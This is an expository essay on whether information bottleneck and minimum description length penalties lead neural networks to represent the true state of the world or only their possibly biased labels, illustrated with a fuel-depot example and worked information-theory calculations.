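# Do information bottleneck and description length penalties favor true representations or merely compressed ones?

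## The question and the terms it uses

The information bottleneck, from information theory, and minimum description length, from statistics, are principles that treat learning as a kind of compression. In machine learning, each can serve as a penalty. An information bottleneck penalizes every bit a model retains about its inputs, while minimum description length penalizes every bit needed to write down the rule the model has learned. Researchers who use such penalties often hope that they will lead a model to discard accidental patterns in its training data and keep the real ones.

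Training rewards a model for predicting labels, which are records of the world made by people or instruments. These records can be wrong, sometimes systematically. The question is whether a compression penalty pushes learned features toward the true state of the world or toward whatever predicts the labels.

### World state, input, label and representation

A tank at a hypothetical fuel depot has a sight glass, a transparent strip that shows the fuel inside, and a dial gauge whose needle points to "full" or "empty". A camera photographs both every morning. A clerk reads the needle and enters the level in a log, and the depot trains a neural network to predict the clerk's entry from the photograph.

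The world state, W, is the fact of interest, here whether the tank is actually full, regardless of what anyone records. The input, X, is what the network receives, here the photograph. The label or supervision signal, Y, is what the network learns to predict, here the log entry. The representation, Z, is the set of numbers that the network computes from the photograph and uses to make its final prediction. The network has access to W only through the photograph, and its training never compares its predictions with W.

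If the gauge jams, the needle no longer tracks the fuel, but it still predicts the log entry because the clerk copies its reading. A network that relies on the needle will then score perfectly against the log but get the fuel level wrong, while one that relies on the sight glass will get the fuel level right but score worse in training on the days of the jam.

This happens outside depots too. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The relevant world state was illness, but the algorithm predicted the cost of care. Less was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

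A feature can even predict a higher value of the label and a lower value of the truth. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider algorithms that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offenses to build up a given record where there are more police, so that person has probably offended less in the past and, if neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, is less likely to offend in future. Using neighborhood to improve predictions of arrest (Y) can therefore make them a worse guide to offending (W).

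### Information in bits

Both penalties use a measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information gained from an observation that rules out half of the probability. The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average number of bits gained by learning its value, which is equivalent to the uncertainty beforehand. It equals the sum, over all values x, of p(x) log₂(1/p(x)). Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, illustrate entropy with marbles drawn from an urn. Four equally likely colors give an entropy of 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the draw is easier to guess and the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. If one color is certain, the entropy is zero.

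Mutual information, I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A|B) is the average uncertainty that remains once B is known. Suppose the urn holds objects of various shapes in four equally likely colors, and an observer sees only the shape. If every shape leaves two equally likely colors, shape and color share 1 bit. If each shape comes in only one color, they share 2 bits, and if shape has no bearing on color, they share none.

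Suppose the depot's tank is full on half of all days, so that H(W) is 1 bit, and the needle is wrong on one day in ten, whether or not the tank is full. Someone who knows the needle's position still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tank, so needle and tank share about 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate therefore removes nearly half of the information the needle could carry about the tank.

The last term is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning either one gives no further information about the other. Suppose the clerk also miscopies the needle one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the tank. The entry and the tank are still related, since the tank is more likely to be full when the entry is "full". But someone who has already seen the needle learns nothing more about the fuel from the entry.

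Whenever variables form a chain like this, processing cannot add information about the original source. This is the data-processing inequality. Bédard (2025) proves it in a few lines in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* and notes that it holds for random processing as well as for fixed rules. In the depot, the two sources of error together make the log wrong on 18% of days, and the information about the tank drops from 0.53 bits at the needle to 0.32 bits in the log.

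The same inequality applies to the network. Once training has fixed its weights, Z depends on the photograph alone, so Z can hold no more information about the label or the tank than the photograph does. Much of the dispute over compression is about whether a representation that comes close to the limit for the label also comes close to the limit for the tank, which the inequality does not guarantee.

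### The two objectives

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from a problem in lossy compression, which shortens a description by discarding detail. Discarding more always shortens it further, so one needs a standard for which details matter, and for a signal such as speech nobody knows the right standard in advance. The paper defines the relevant details as those that help to predict a second variable. In speech recordings, for example, these are the details that help to predict the words if the second variable is the transcript, or who is talking if it is the speaker's name.

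In the notation used here, the information bottleneck (IB) chooses the representation that minimizes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term is the average number of bits Z contains about each input. The second is the number of bits Z contains about the label, weighted by β. At β = 0, every photograph maps to the same point. As β grows, Z includes finer detail. The method relaxes the older idea of a minimal sufficient statistic, which is the coarsest summary of the input that predicts the label as well as the whole input does. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. W does not appear in the objective, so "relevant" means relevant to Y, which in the depot is the clerk's log.

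Minimum description length (MDL) goes back to Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, who observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes to have produced them. The principle is to choose the model that minimizes

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can write out every time in full. It is shorter to state Newton's law once and then list only the small deviations from it. A more elaborate formula would shrink the deviations further, but beyond some point the formula costs more than it saves.

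For the depot the sum is easy to work out. Take 1,000 log entries, half of them "full", and a recipient who already has the photographs. Without any rule the entries cost 1,000 bits. With a rule that matches 900 of them, a suitable code needs about 469 bits to specify the entries, so the rule is worth having if one can state it in fewer than 531 bits. (This is a two-part code, with the rule first and the data after it; a prequential code gets at description length differently, by predicting each new batch of data from a model trained on the earlier ones.)

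Both penalties reward compression, but they measure different things. The bottleneck penalty depends on how many bits Z keeps about each input, however complicated the computation that selects them. MDL measures the bits needed to write down the rule, regardless of how much of each input passes through it. A rule that copies the entire photograph into Z has a small description length because it takes one line to write, but a large bottleneck penalty because it keeps everything. The reverse is true of a table that assigns "full" or "empty" to each of a million photographs with no pattern. It keeps at most one bit per photograph, but writing it down takes about a million bits.

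### What makes a representation truthful

A representation is truthful if the world state can be read from it, even where the label is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to meet this condition. If the log is right about the tank on 90% of days, a representation that contains only a perfect copy of the log is also right on those days and wrong on all of the other 10%.

Whether W "can be read" from Z also depends on the reader, but mutual information ignores how hard the reading is. A photograph scrambled with a fixed cipher carries exactly as many bits about the tank as the original, though nobody without the key can use them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Computation can increase this usable information, as deciphering the photograph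 does, but it cannot increase Shannon information, by the data-processing inequality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a representation may hold a great deal of information about a variable in a form so tangled that a linear predictor can extract little of it. A claim that Z contains the truth should therefore specify the reader, which is usually a probe, a small separate model trained to predict W from Z on examples where researchers already know W.

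A network can contain the truth without stating it. The depot's network might keep both the needle and the fuel level in Z, while its final layer uses only the needle, because the needle predicts the log. A probe would then find the truth inside a network that answers "full" for an empty tank. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related distinction between carrying information about the world and believing something about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions for belief in a large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text. On their account, the model would have to mark sentences internally as true or false, in a way that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and use those markings to produce its output. A truthful representation, as defined above, need not meet that last condition.

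Good predictions on new data of the same kind don't guarantee either property. Researchers usually test a trained model on examples held back from training, but those examples come from the same source and share its defects. One such defect is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe systems for reading chest X-rays that appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. However, even testing in a new setting may not reveal errors in the labels themselves, if the new labels share those errors. In the health-cost case, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, and *Representational Veracity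 in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional test of predictive validity.

### Two intuitions and three cases

Two intuitions about compression conflict. The first is that the true explanation is the shortest one. On this view, penalizing description length also penalizes error, because the world is consistent and one rule covers all the correct answers, while mistakes vary and each needs its own description. Krestnikov (2026) makes this argument in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* for a body of text that answers each mathematical problem once correctly and once at random. An ideal minimum description length (MDL) learner can store the correct answers in that text as a method, but must memorize the wrong ones problem by problem.

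The second intuition is that a compressor keeps only what it is graded on. An MP3 file, for example, leaves out real frequencies that people cannot normally hear. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Learning is Forgetting*, where they describe language models as retaining only the information relevant to their training objective. If the needle is enough to predict the log, the compressor can discard the fuel level in the sight glass. Krestnikov grants that "models compress text, not reality".

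MDL theory supports the first intuition less than one might expect. Grünwald insists that preferring simple models is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen went further and held that inference should involve only models and data, with no "true state of nature". The second intuition does not follow merely from the fact that training rewards prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. A network might likewise come to represent the tank because that helps it predict the log.

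The better intuition to follow may well depend on how the label goes wrong. E stands for whether the label is wrong on a given day. There are three pure cases.

| Case | In the depot | Relation of the error to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | The clerk's pen slips on one day in ten, and nothing in the photograph shows it | The photograph carries no information about the error: I(E;X) = 0 |
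| Consistent errors | The needle jams at "full" in frost, and the clerk copies it | The photograph settles whether the entry is wrong: H(E\|X) = 0 |
| No errors in training | The gauge works on every day the training data cover | There is no error to predict: H(E) = 0 |

Real labels usually contain both random and patterned errors. The health-cost labels were wrong in a patterned way, and no doubt they also contained clerical mistakes. The distinction still matters because analysts often assume errors are random without checking. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues remark that studies of measurement error have paid less attention to errors in the outcome than to errors in the explanatory variables, perhaps because researchers assume that outcome errors are random noise.

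The third case does no harm on the training data. If the needle and the fuel level agree in every photograph, a network that reads the needle and a network that reads the sight glass make identical predictions, so adding more such photographs can't distinguish them. Which network training produces then depends only on the penalty or some other bias in the training process. The depot will find out which one it has when the gauge first jams and the needle stops matching the fuel level.

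## What the information bottleneck keeps in the ideal case

Two assumptions make it possible to calculate exactly what a bottleneck would keep at the depot. The first is that the joint distribution p(x,y), meaning how often each photograph occurs and how often each label goes with it, is known rather than estimated from a limited log. The second is that Z can be any function of the photograph, including a random one, with no network limiting what it can compute. Tishby and colleagues made both assumptions and treated collecting a good enough sample as a separate problem. If Z loses the fuel level even under these assumptions, the objective must be the cause.

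### Merging inputs that predict the same label

In the objective I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), call the first term the cost of a representation and I(Z;Y) its yield. Call each value that Z can take a codeword. The data-processing inequality caps the yield at I(X;Y), and the shortfall has a simple form:

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = the average, over x and z, of D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)].

Here p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the photograph, and p(y|z) is the probability given only the codeword. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the label with a code designed for p(y|z) when the true probabilities are p(y|x). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because I(X;Y) does not depend on the choice of Z, minimizing the objective is the same as minimizing

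I(X;Z) + β × (average divergence).

As β grows without limit, the penalty on any divergence above zero does too, so in the limit there can be none. Two photographs can then share a codeword only if they have the same p(y|x), so the codeword determines T, the variable that records which p(y|x) a photograph has. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;Z) is at least I(X;T). Setting Z equal to T reaches that minimum and leaves no divergence. The most compressed representation that keeps all the information about Y therefore merges all inputs with the same p(y|x) and separates all others.

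T is the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*), and the argument above shows that T meets this definition. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) notes that the theorem linking the bottleneck to minimal sufficient statistics holds only for discrete variables, but digital photographs and log entries are discrete.

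The objective does not include W, so the optimum merges two photographs with the same p(y|x) even if one shows a full tank and the other an empty one. T determines the fuel level without error only if photographs that differ in fuel level also differ in p(y|x).

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, pointed out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had already described the same partition of inputs while trying to explain what causation is. They recommend the exact partition over a lossy bottleneck when the goal is to represent the causal structure of a natural process. This recommendation favors truth only about the process that leads from X to Y, so in the depot example the partition describes the clerk's habits.

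Suppose the clerk knows nothing about the tank beyond what the photograph shows. In the limit of large β, the tank and the log entry are then conditionally independent given T, so by the data-processing inequality T holds at least as many bits about the tank as the log does. The ideal bottleneck is therefore at least as informative about the world as its labels, and whether it is more informative depends on what kinds of errors the labels contain.

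### The equations for finite β

At finite β, the optimum can give up some yield to save cost. Shalizi and Crutchfield put the exchange rate at 1/β bits of prediction for each bit saved. Tishby and colleagues found the conditions that any optimum must satisfy by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p(z|x) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one:

p(z|x) = [p(z) / N(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

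p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)

p(z) = Σₓ p(z|x) p(x)

The first equation gives the probability that photograph x receives codeword z. The factor p(z), the codeword's overall frequency, favors codewords that are already common. This leads more photographs to share a codeword and reduces the information that codewords carry about photographs. The exponential counteracts this by favoring codewords whose predictions are close to the photograph's, and β sets how strongly. (With D in bits, the base is 2 instead of e.) The constant N(x,β) makes the probabilities for each photograph sum to one.

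In the second equation, a codeword's prediction is the average of its photographs' predictions, weighted by p(x|z), which follows from p(z|x) by Bayes' rule. The third gives how often each codeword occurs. Once someone has chosen Y, the derivation yields the divergence as the measure of lost detail, so nobody has to choose that measure separately.

The three equations are called self-consistent because each depends on the others. They are solved by starting from a guess, computing each in turn and repeating. Tishby and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, but not that it finds the best solution. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, stresses that an optimum must satisfy the equations, but a solution to them need not be an optimum. For example, if the probability of each codeword is the same for every photograph, all codewords predict the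 same thing. The exponentials for a given photograph are then all equal, and another round of the calculation changes nothing. This representation satisfies the equations at every β, even though it keeps no information about the photographs.

The first equation depends on a photograph only through p(y|x). Photographs with the same p(y|x) therefore have the same probability of being assigned each codeword at any finite β.

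When inputs and labels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the information bottleneck has an explicit solution. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe Z as a noisy linear projection of X that gains one direction at a time as β passes a series of critical values. The directions most strongly correlated with Y enter first. If Y is a single number, only one direction enters, however large β becomes. A second quantity that is visible in X but uncorrelated with that direction is lost entirely, no matter how important it is in the world.

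### The tank and the gauge in three cases

Suppose the depot's tank is full with probability 1/2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the needle's only fault is now that it sticks at "full" with probability 0.1 each day, regardless of the fuel level. A stuck needle is wrong only when the tank is empty, so the gauge reading, G, is wrong on 5% of days. The photograph shows both the sight glass and the needle clearly, so X determines both W and G.

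The table compares a representation that keeps only the fuel level with one that keeps only the gauge reading. The cases differ in how the label is made, and in the last case the needle never sticks.

| Case | Z = W: cost, yield (bits) | Z = G: cost, yield (bits) | Optimum at large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors: the clerk copies the needle | 1.000, 0.758 | 0.993, 0.993 | G |
| Random errors: the clerk reads the sight glass but slips on 10% of days | 1.000, 0.531 | 0.993, 0.424 | W |
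| No errors in training: the needle never sticks | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | Either |

**Consistent errors.** When the clerk copies the needle, p(y|x) depends only on the needle, so the minimal sufficient statistic is G. It costs 0.993 bits, slightly less than one bit because the needle points to "full" on 55% of days. The fuel level costs slightly more and yields less, so it has the worse score at every positive β. (At β below 1, keeping nothing beats both.)

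A representation could also keep both the needle G and the fuel level W. Adding W to G takes H(W|G) = 0.242 more bits but provides no more information about the entry, because the needle already determines it. Without a compression penalty, keeping both would score exactly as well as keeping only the needle, so in this case the penalty is the reason to discard the fuel level.

The optimal representation still holds 0.758 bits of information about the tank, as much as the log does. But it is wrong on the same 5% of days as the log, so it is not a true representation of the tank.

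**Random errors.** Suppose the clerk instead reads the sight glass and ignores the needle, but writes the wrong entry on one day in ten, and nothing in the photograph shows which days. The probability of the entry "full" is then 0.9 for every photograph of a full tank and 0.1 for every photograph of an empty one, wherever the needle points. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore sorts photographs by fuel level. It carries only 0.531 bits about the log entry, because no representation can predict the errors, but it carries a full bit about the tank, compared with 0.531 bits for the log itself. A network that reached this optimum would identify the fuel level correctly every day, even though a tenth of the log entries it was trained on were wrong.

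This result depends on β. By the data-processing inequality, a representation never holds more information about the log than about the tank, so when β is 1 or less, no representation beats keeping nothing. Noisy labels raise this threshold. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that the most information a representation can hold about the log is a concave function of the information it holds about the tank, so the first bits kept about the tank are the most informative about the log. The slope of this curve at the origin sets the threshold. For two equally likely states and slips at rate e, the slope is (1 − 2e)², or 0.64 here. Each bit about the tank therefore provides at most 0.64 bits about the log, and the optimum keeps nothing when β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

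A formula in Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, gives the same figure. They consider labels that flip at a rate that depends only on the true class, y*, and show that learning is possible once β exceeds the smallest value, over the classes, of

[1/p(y*) − 1] / [Σ p(y|y*)²/p(y) − 1],

where the sum runs over the recorded labels y. For the depot this is (2 − 1) / (0.82/0.5 − 1) = 1/0.64. The threshold rises steeply as labels get worse. With slips on 45% of days it would be 100, so a setting of β that works for a clean log could prevent any learning from a noisy one. (Wu and colleagues also observed thresholds of this kind in trained networks.)

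Above the threshold, the optimum keeps the fuel level but adds noise to it. Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, a result from the 1970s, gives an exact solution for two states and symmetric errors. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) notes that the noise in the best encoder has the same symmetric form as the noise in the labels. Z copies the fuel level but flips it with some probability. At β = 2, it flips on 5.4% of days and keeps 0.696 bits of information about the fuel level and 0.407 bits about the label. The flip rate falls to about 0.6% at β = 3 and to about one day in 6,500 at β = 5.

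The first self-consistent equation gives the same figure for β = 2. For a photograph of a full tank, the divergence is 0.012 bits from the codeword "full" and 2.076 bits from the codeword "empty", a difference of 2.064 bits. The two codewords are equally common, so the odds of receiving "empty" are 2 to the power −2 × 2.064, or 0.057 to 1, which is a probability of 5.4%. These errors come from compression, not from the clerk's slips on particular days.

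Real logs usually contain both kinds of error. If the clerk copies the needle but slips on one day in ten, the probability of "full" is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the needle. The minimal sufficient statistic is then G, which yields 0.526 bits. The ideal bottleneck therefore filters out the clerk's slips but keeps the gauge's fault.

If the needle never sticks in training, G and W are equal on every day with nonzero probability. A representation that keeps either one has 1 bit of information about the photograph and 1 bit about the target, so the objective is 1 − β for both. Keeping both gives the same value, because a second copy of the same fact adds no mutual information. Photographs in which the needle and sight glass disagree have probability zero, so they contribute nothing to either term, and a larger β does not help distinguish G from W.

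A few errors are enough to break the tie, though the margin is small. If the needle sticks on one day in a thousand and the clerk copies it, G scores better than W by about 0.006β bits, compared with about 0.24β in the original example. The exact optimum still discards the fuel level, but some other bias in training could easily outweigh such a small difference.

### Labels that are a function of the input

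In the first and third cases, the photograph X completely determines the label Y. A representation's information about the label can never exceed its information about the photograph, or H(Y), the entropy of the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that in these cases the best representations reach whichever limit is lower. The trade-off curve therefore rises from the origin with slope 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), then stays flat. At the depot, when the clerk copies the needle, this corner is at 0.993 bits.

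Adjusting β therefore can't single out a point partway along the sloping line. Every value above 1 selects the corner, every value below 1 selects the representation that keeps nothing, and at exactly 1 all the points on the line tie. (Kolchinsky and colleagues attach β to the other term of the objective, so their values are the reciprocals of these.) With random errors, by contrast, the curve bends, and each β above the threshold selects a different point.

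Representations on the line also need not group similar things together as compression gets stronger. For a set of labeled pictures, such grouping might mean merging border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that a representation can always do as well while ignoring similarity, by copying the label with some probability and otherwise outputting a fixed value. At the depot, a representation that copied the needle on a random half of all days and was blank on the rest would carry 0.496 bits about the input and 0.496 bits about the target.

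They acknowledge that more interesting representations may exist at the same points. But on the sloping line, Z carries as much information about the label as about the photograph, so it carries nothing about the photograph beyond what it carries about the label. Every optimal representation there is therefore a full or partial copy of the log, and a reader can't learn more about the tank from it than from the log itself.

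Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the cost term to reach the points between the origin and the corner. They tested both objectives on images of handwritten digits. The standard one produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each digit, and total collapse. The squared version produced intermediate numbers of clusters, but the groupings had no evident meaning and changed from run to run. One solution put eight of the ten digits in a single cluster and left 1 and 7 on their own. Squaring the cost does not recover the fuel level either, because keeping W does not give a point on the curve. At a cost of 1 bit, the curve reaches 0.993, while W yields 0.758.

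If a network with several layers classifies every training example correctly, each layer must contain all the information in the label. Later layers can be more compressed than earlier ones, but they must predict the label just as well. So even if the last layer of the depot's network holds only the needle, an earlier layer may still hold the fuel level.

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that these results also hold approximately when the label is almost a function of the input. They observe that in most real training sets each input occurs only once. Within such a set, the label is a function of the input, however the label was produced. If the depot has one photograph for each day, the clerk's error on a given day belongs to a particular photograph, and nothing in the data marks it as random. The minimal sufficient statistic computed from those records would sort photographs by what the clerk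 wrote, including the errors. The favorable result for random errors therefore depends on knowing p(x,y), or on something that stops the model from treating each photograph as unique.

### Using the world state as the target

One could reply that the depot has chosen the wrong Y. Tishby and colleagues leave that choice to the user, so anyone who wants the fuel level could minimize I(X;Z) − βI(Z;W) instead. The same derivation holds with W in place of Y, and at large β the optimum keeps everything the photograph shows about the tank.

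This is correct, but it assumes that a record of W exists. Someone must have measured the fuel independently of the gauge, for example with a dipstick, and those readings then become the label. They may be much better than the clerk's entries, but we still have to ask how they go wrong. The measurements must also include days when the needle was stuck, or the third case applies again.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that first predict concepts people can understand and then use those concepts to predict a final label. Training penalizes the information that the concepts keep about the input. The method requires a data set in which someone has already recorded "ground-truth" values of the concepts for each training example.

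If a perfect record of W exists, the bottleneck is no longer what makes the representation truthful. Any representation with full yield then contains the fuel level, with or without a penalty, and compression only removes the rest. The penalty would matter more for truth if it could recover W without such a record, and in the ideal case it does so only when the errors are random. (A log that also recorded other facts that depend on the fuel level would change what counts as sufficient.)

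Occasional dipstick readings can be enough to preserve the fuel level. Suppose the clerk uses a dipstick on one day in ten, chosen at random, and copies the needle on the others, without noting which method was used. When the tank is empty and the needle is stuck, the entry reads "full" with probability 0.9 instead of 1. Photographs of that case no longer have the same p(y|x) as photographs of a full tank, so the minimal sufficient statistic separates them, and anyone can read the fuel level from it without error.

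The gain in predictive information is small, however. Keeping the fuel level as well as the needle reading still adds 0.242 bits of information about the input, and now adds about 0.018 bits about the clerk's entry. A clean copy of both therefore scores better than a copy of the needle alone only when β exceeds about 14. Even then, a final layer that reports the most likely entry will answer "full" when the tank is empty and the needle is stuck, because the clerk usually writes "full" in that case.

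## The bottleneck penalty in trained networks

The ideal-case calculations assumed a complete table of how often each photograph occurs with each log entry, but no such table exists for real photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exact objective with a loss that an ordinary network can minimize by gradient descent. Researchers have since added the same loss to reward models, which learn to predict human judgements.

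### A loss that a network can minimize

An ordinary network computes one fixed Z for each photograph. In the variational version, the encoder (the part of the network that turns X into Z) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in Z, then draws that number at random from the Gaussian distribution they define. The wider the distributions, the more they overlap, and the harder it is to tell from Z which photograph produced it. The network computes each draw as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number from a fixed distribution, so training can adjust both outputs in the usual way.

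The compression term comes next. I(X;Z) is the average divergence between p(z|x), the distribution of Z for one photograph, and p(z), its distribution over all photographs. Calculating p(z) would require averaging over every possible photograph, so Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed distribution, r(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. This gives

average of D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + D[p(z) ‖ r(z)].

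A divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

For the prediction term, a second network, the decoder, estimates the probability q(y|z) of each label from Z. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|z), is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using its predictions. This can't be less than H(Y|Z), so I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the cross-entropy. With β on the prediction term, as in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), the network minimizes the average over training examples of

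D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] − β log q(y|z).

Apart from the constant βH(Y), this is an upper bound on the original objective. (Alemi and colleagues attach β to the other term, so the value below is the reciprocal of theirs.)

They tested the loss on handwritten digits, where the best setting gave an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without the penalty. Errors rose sharply once Z held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. They also tested it on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features from an existing network. At β = 100, Z held about 45 bits per image and the network classified 80.12% of images correctly. Without the compression term, Z held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%.

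Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most about 10 bits. The 45-bit figure is an upper bound, and some of those bits may record uncertainty about the class, but others could hold facts that aren't needed to predict the label. A trained bottleneck might therefore keep a fuel level that the ideal one would discard.

The penalized network was also harder to fool with altered images. When Alemi and colleagues altered 30 images to make it answer "soccer ball", 13 attempts failed, while every attempt on the ordinary networks succeeded. It isn't clear that the bottleneck itself caused this. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) reports an argument by Amjad and Geiger that such gains are side effects of the variational substitute and other techniques used with it.

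### What the bound controls

If the penalty averages 5 bits, Z holds at most 5 bits about the photograph, but it may hold much less, because the penalty also includes the mismatch between p(z) and r(z). Suppose Z is a single number, centered on +2 for full tanks and −2 for empty ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It carries just under 1 bit, but the penalty is 3.34 bits. Halving every value of Z lowers the penalty to 2.05 bits without changing the information. A value of β that would preserve a clean copy of the fuel level in the ideal case may therefore be too small for a network trained this way.

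The bound also doesn't determine which bits Z keeps. That depends on the recorded label, as in the ideal case. Alemi and colleagues call this the "ground truth label", but the formula works the same way when the label is wrong.

### Do networks compress without a penalty?

Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a well-trained network approach the information bottleneck's optimum even without an added penalty. If so, the ideal-case results would apply to ordinary training too.

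Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks with up to seven hidden layers. The artificial task was to assign a yes-or-no label to each of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs. The neurons used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

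Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. The researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed that the compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

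Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the second phase depended on the choice of tanh. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged, showed no compression phase but still generalized well, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). One possible explanation is the binning. As weights grow during training, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1, so more inputs share the outermost bins, whereas ReLU outputs have no upper limit at which to pile up.

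In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues identified a more basic problem. In a network without noise whose neurons use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, so training cannot reduce it. The 4,096 equally likely patterns contain 12 bits, and Z also contains 12 bits as long as each pattern produces a different output, however close together the outputs are. The drop measured in the 2017 experiment was in how well the bins separated the patterns. At the depot, a network without noise could likewise retain the fuel level as a tiny difference between outputs. That difference would count in full as Shannon information, but a probe of limited precision would miss it.

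Later results are mixed. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites one study that found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information, and another that found both phases in a large image classifier. It also cites Geiger's 2022 review, which concluded that the results depend strongly on the choice of estimator.

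Westphal and colleagues changed the measured quantity instead. Their generalized theory uses synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For example, neither of two random bits alone reveals whether the two differ, but both together determine it. With a complexity term based on synergy, they found compression phases for all five activation functions they tested, while the standard measure showed one only for tanh. However, they still used bins, and the quantity that fell was not I(X;Z), so their result doesn't show that ReLU networks discard information about the input.

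Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct patches of a layer's input from that layer's output, rather than estimating mutual information. In seven of the nine image classifiers they tested, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. But layers with random weights also lost information, and the difference between trained and random layers varied across architectures. Some of the loss therefore comes from the network's architecture, not from anything it learned about the labels. On present evidence, we cannot assume that ordinary training acts as a bottleneck penalty.

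### An encoder that memorizes the labels

Adding noise makes I(X;Z) meaningful again, but a low value can still be misleading if it is measured on the same examples the encoder learned from. In an example from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, a task has two equally common labels, and the encoder maps each training input to its recorded label. Z then holds 1 bit about the input and predicts every training label, so the encoder is an optimal bottleneck on the training data, whatever it does with new inputs.

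This is why the favorable result for random errors fails at the depot when each photograph occurs only once. A lookup table of the clerk's entries takes 1 bit, the same as the fuel level, but provides 1 bit of information about the training log instead of 0.531. The table therefore scores better at every positive β, even though it reproduces all the clerk's errors.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that mutual information ignores how complicated a rule is. To address this weakness, they added noise to the inputs so that the label becomes less certain near the boundary between classes.

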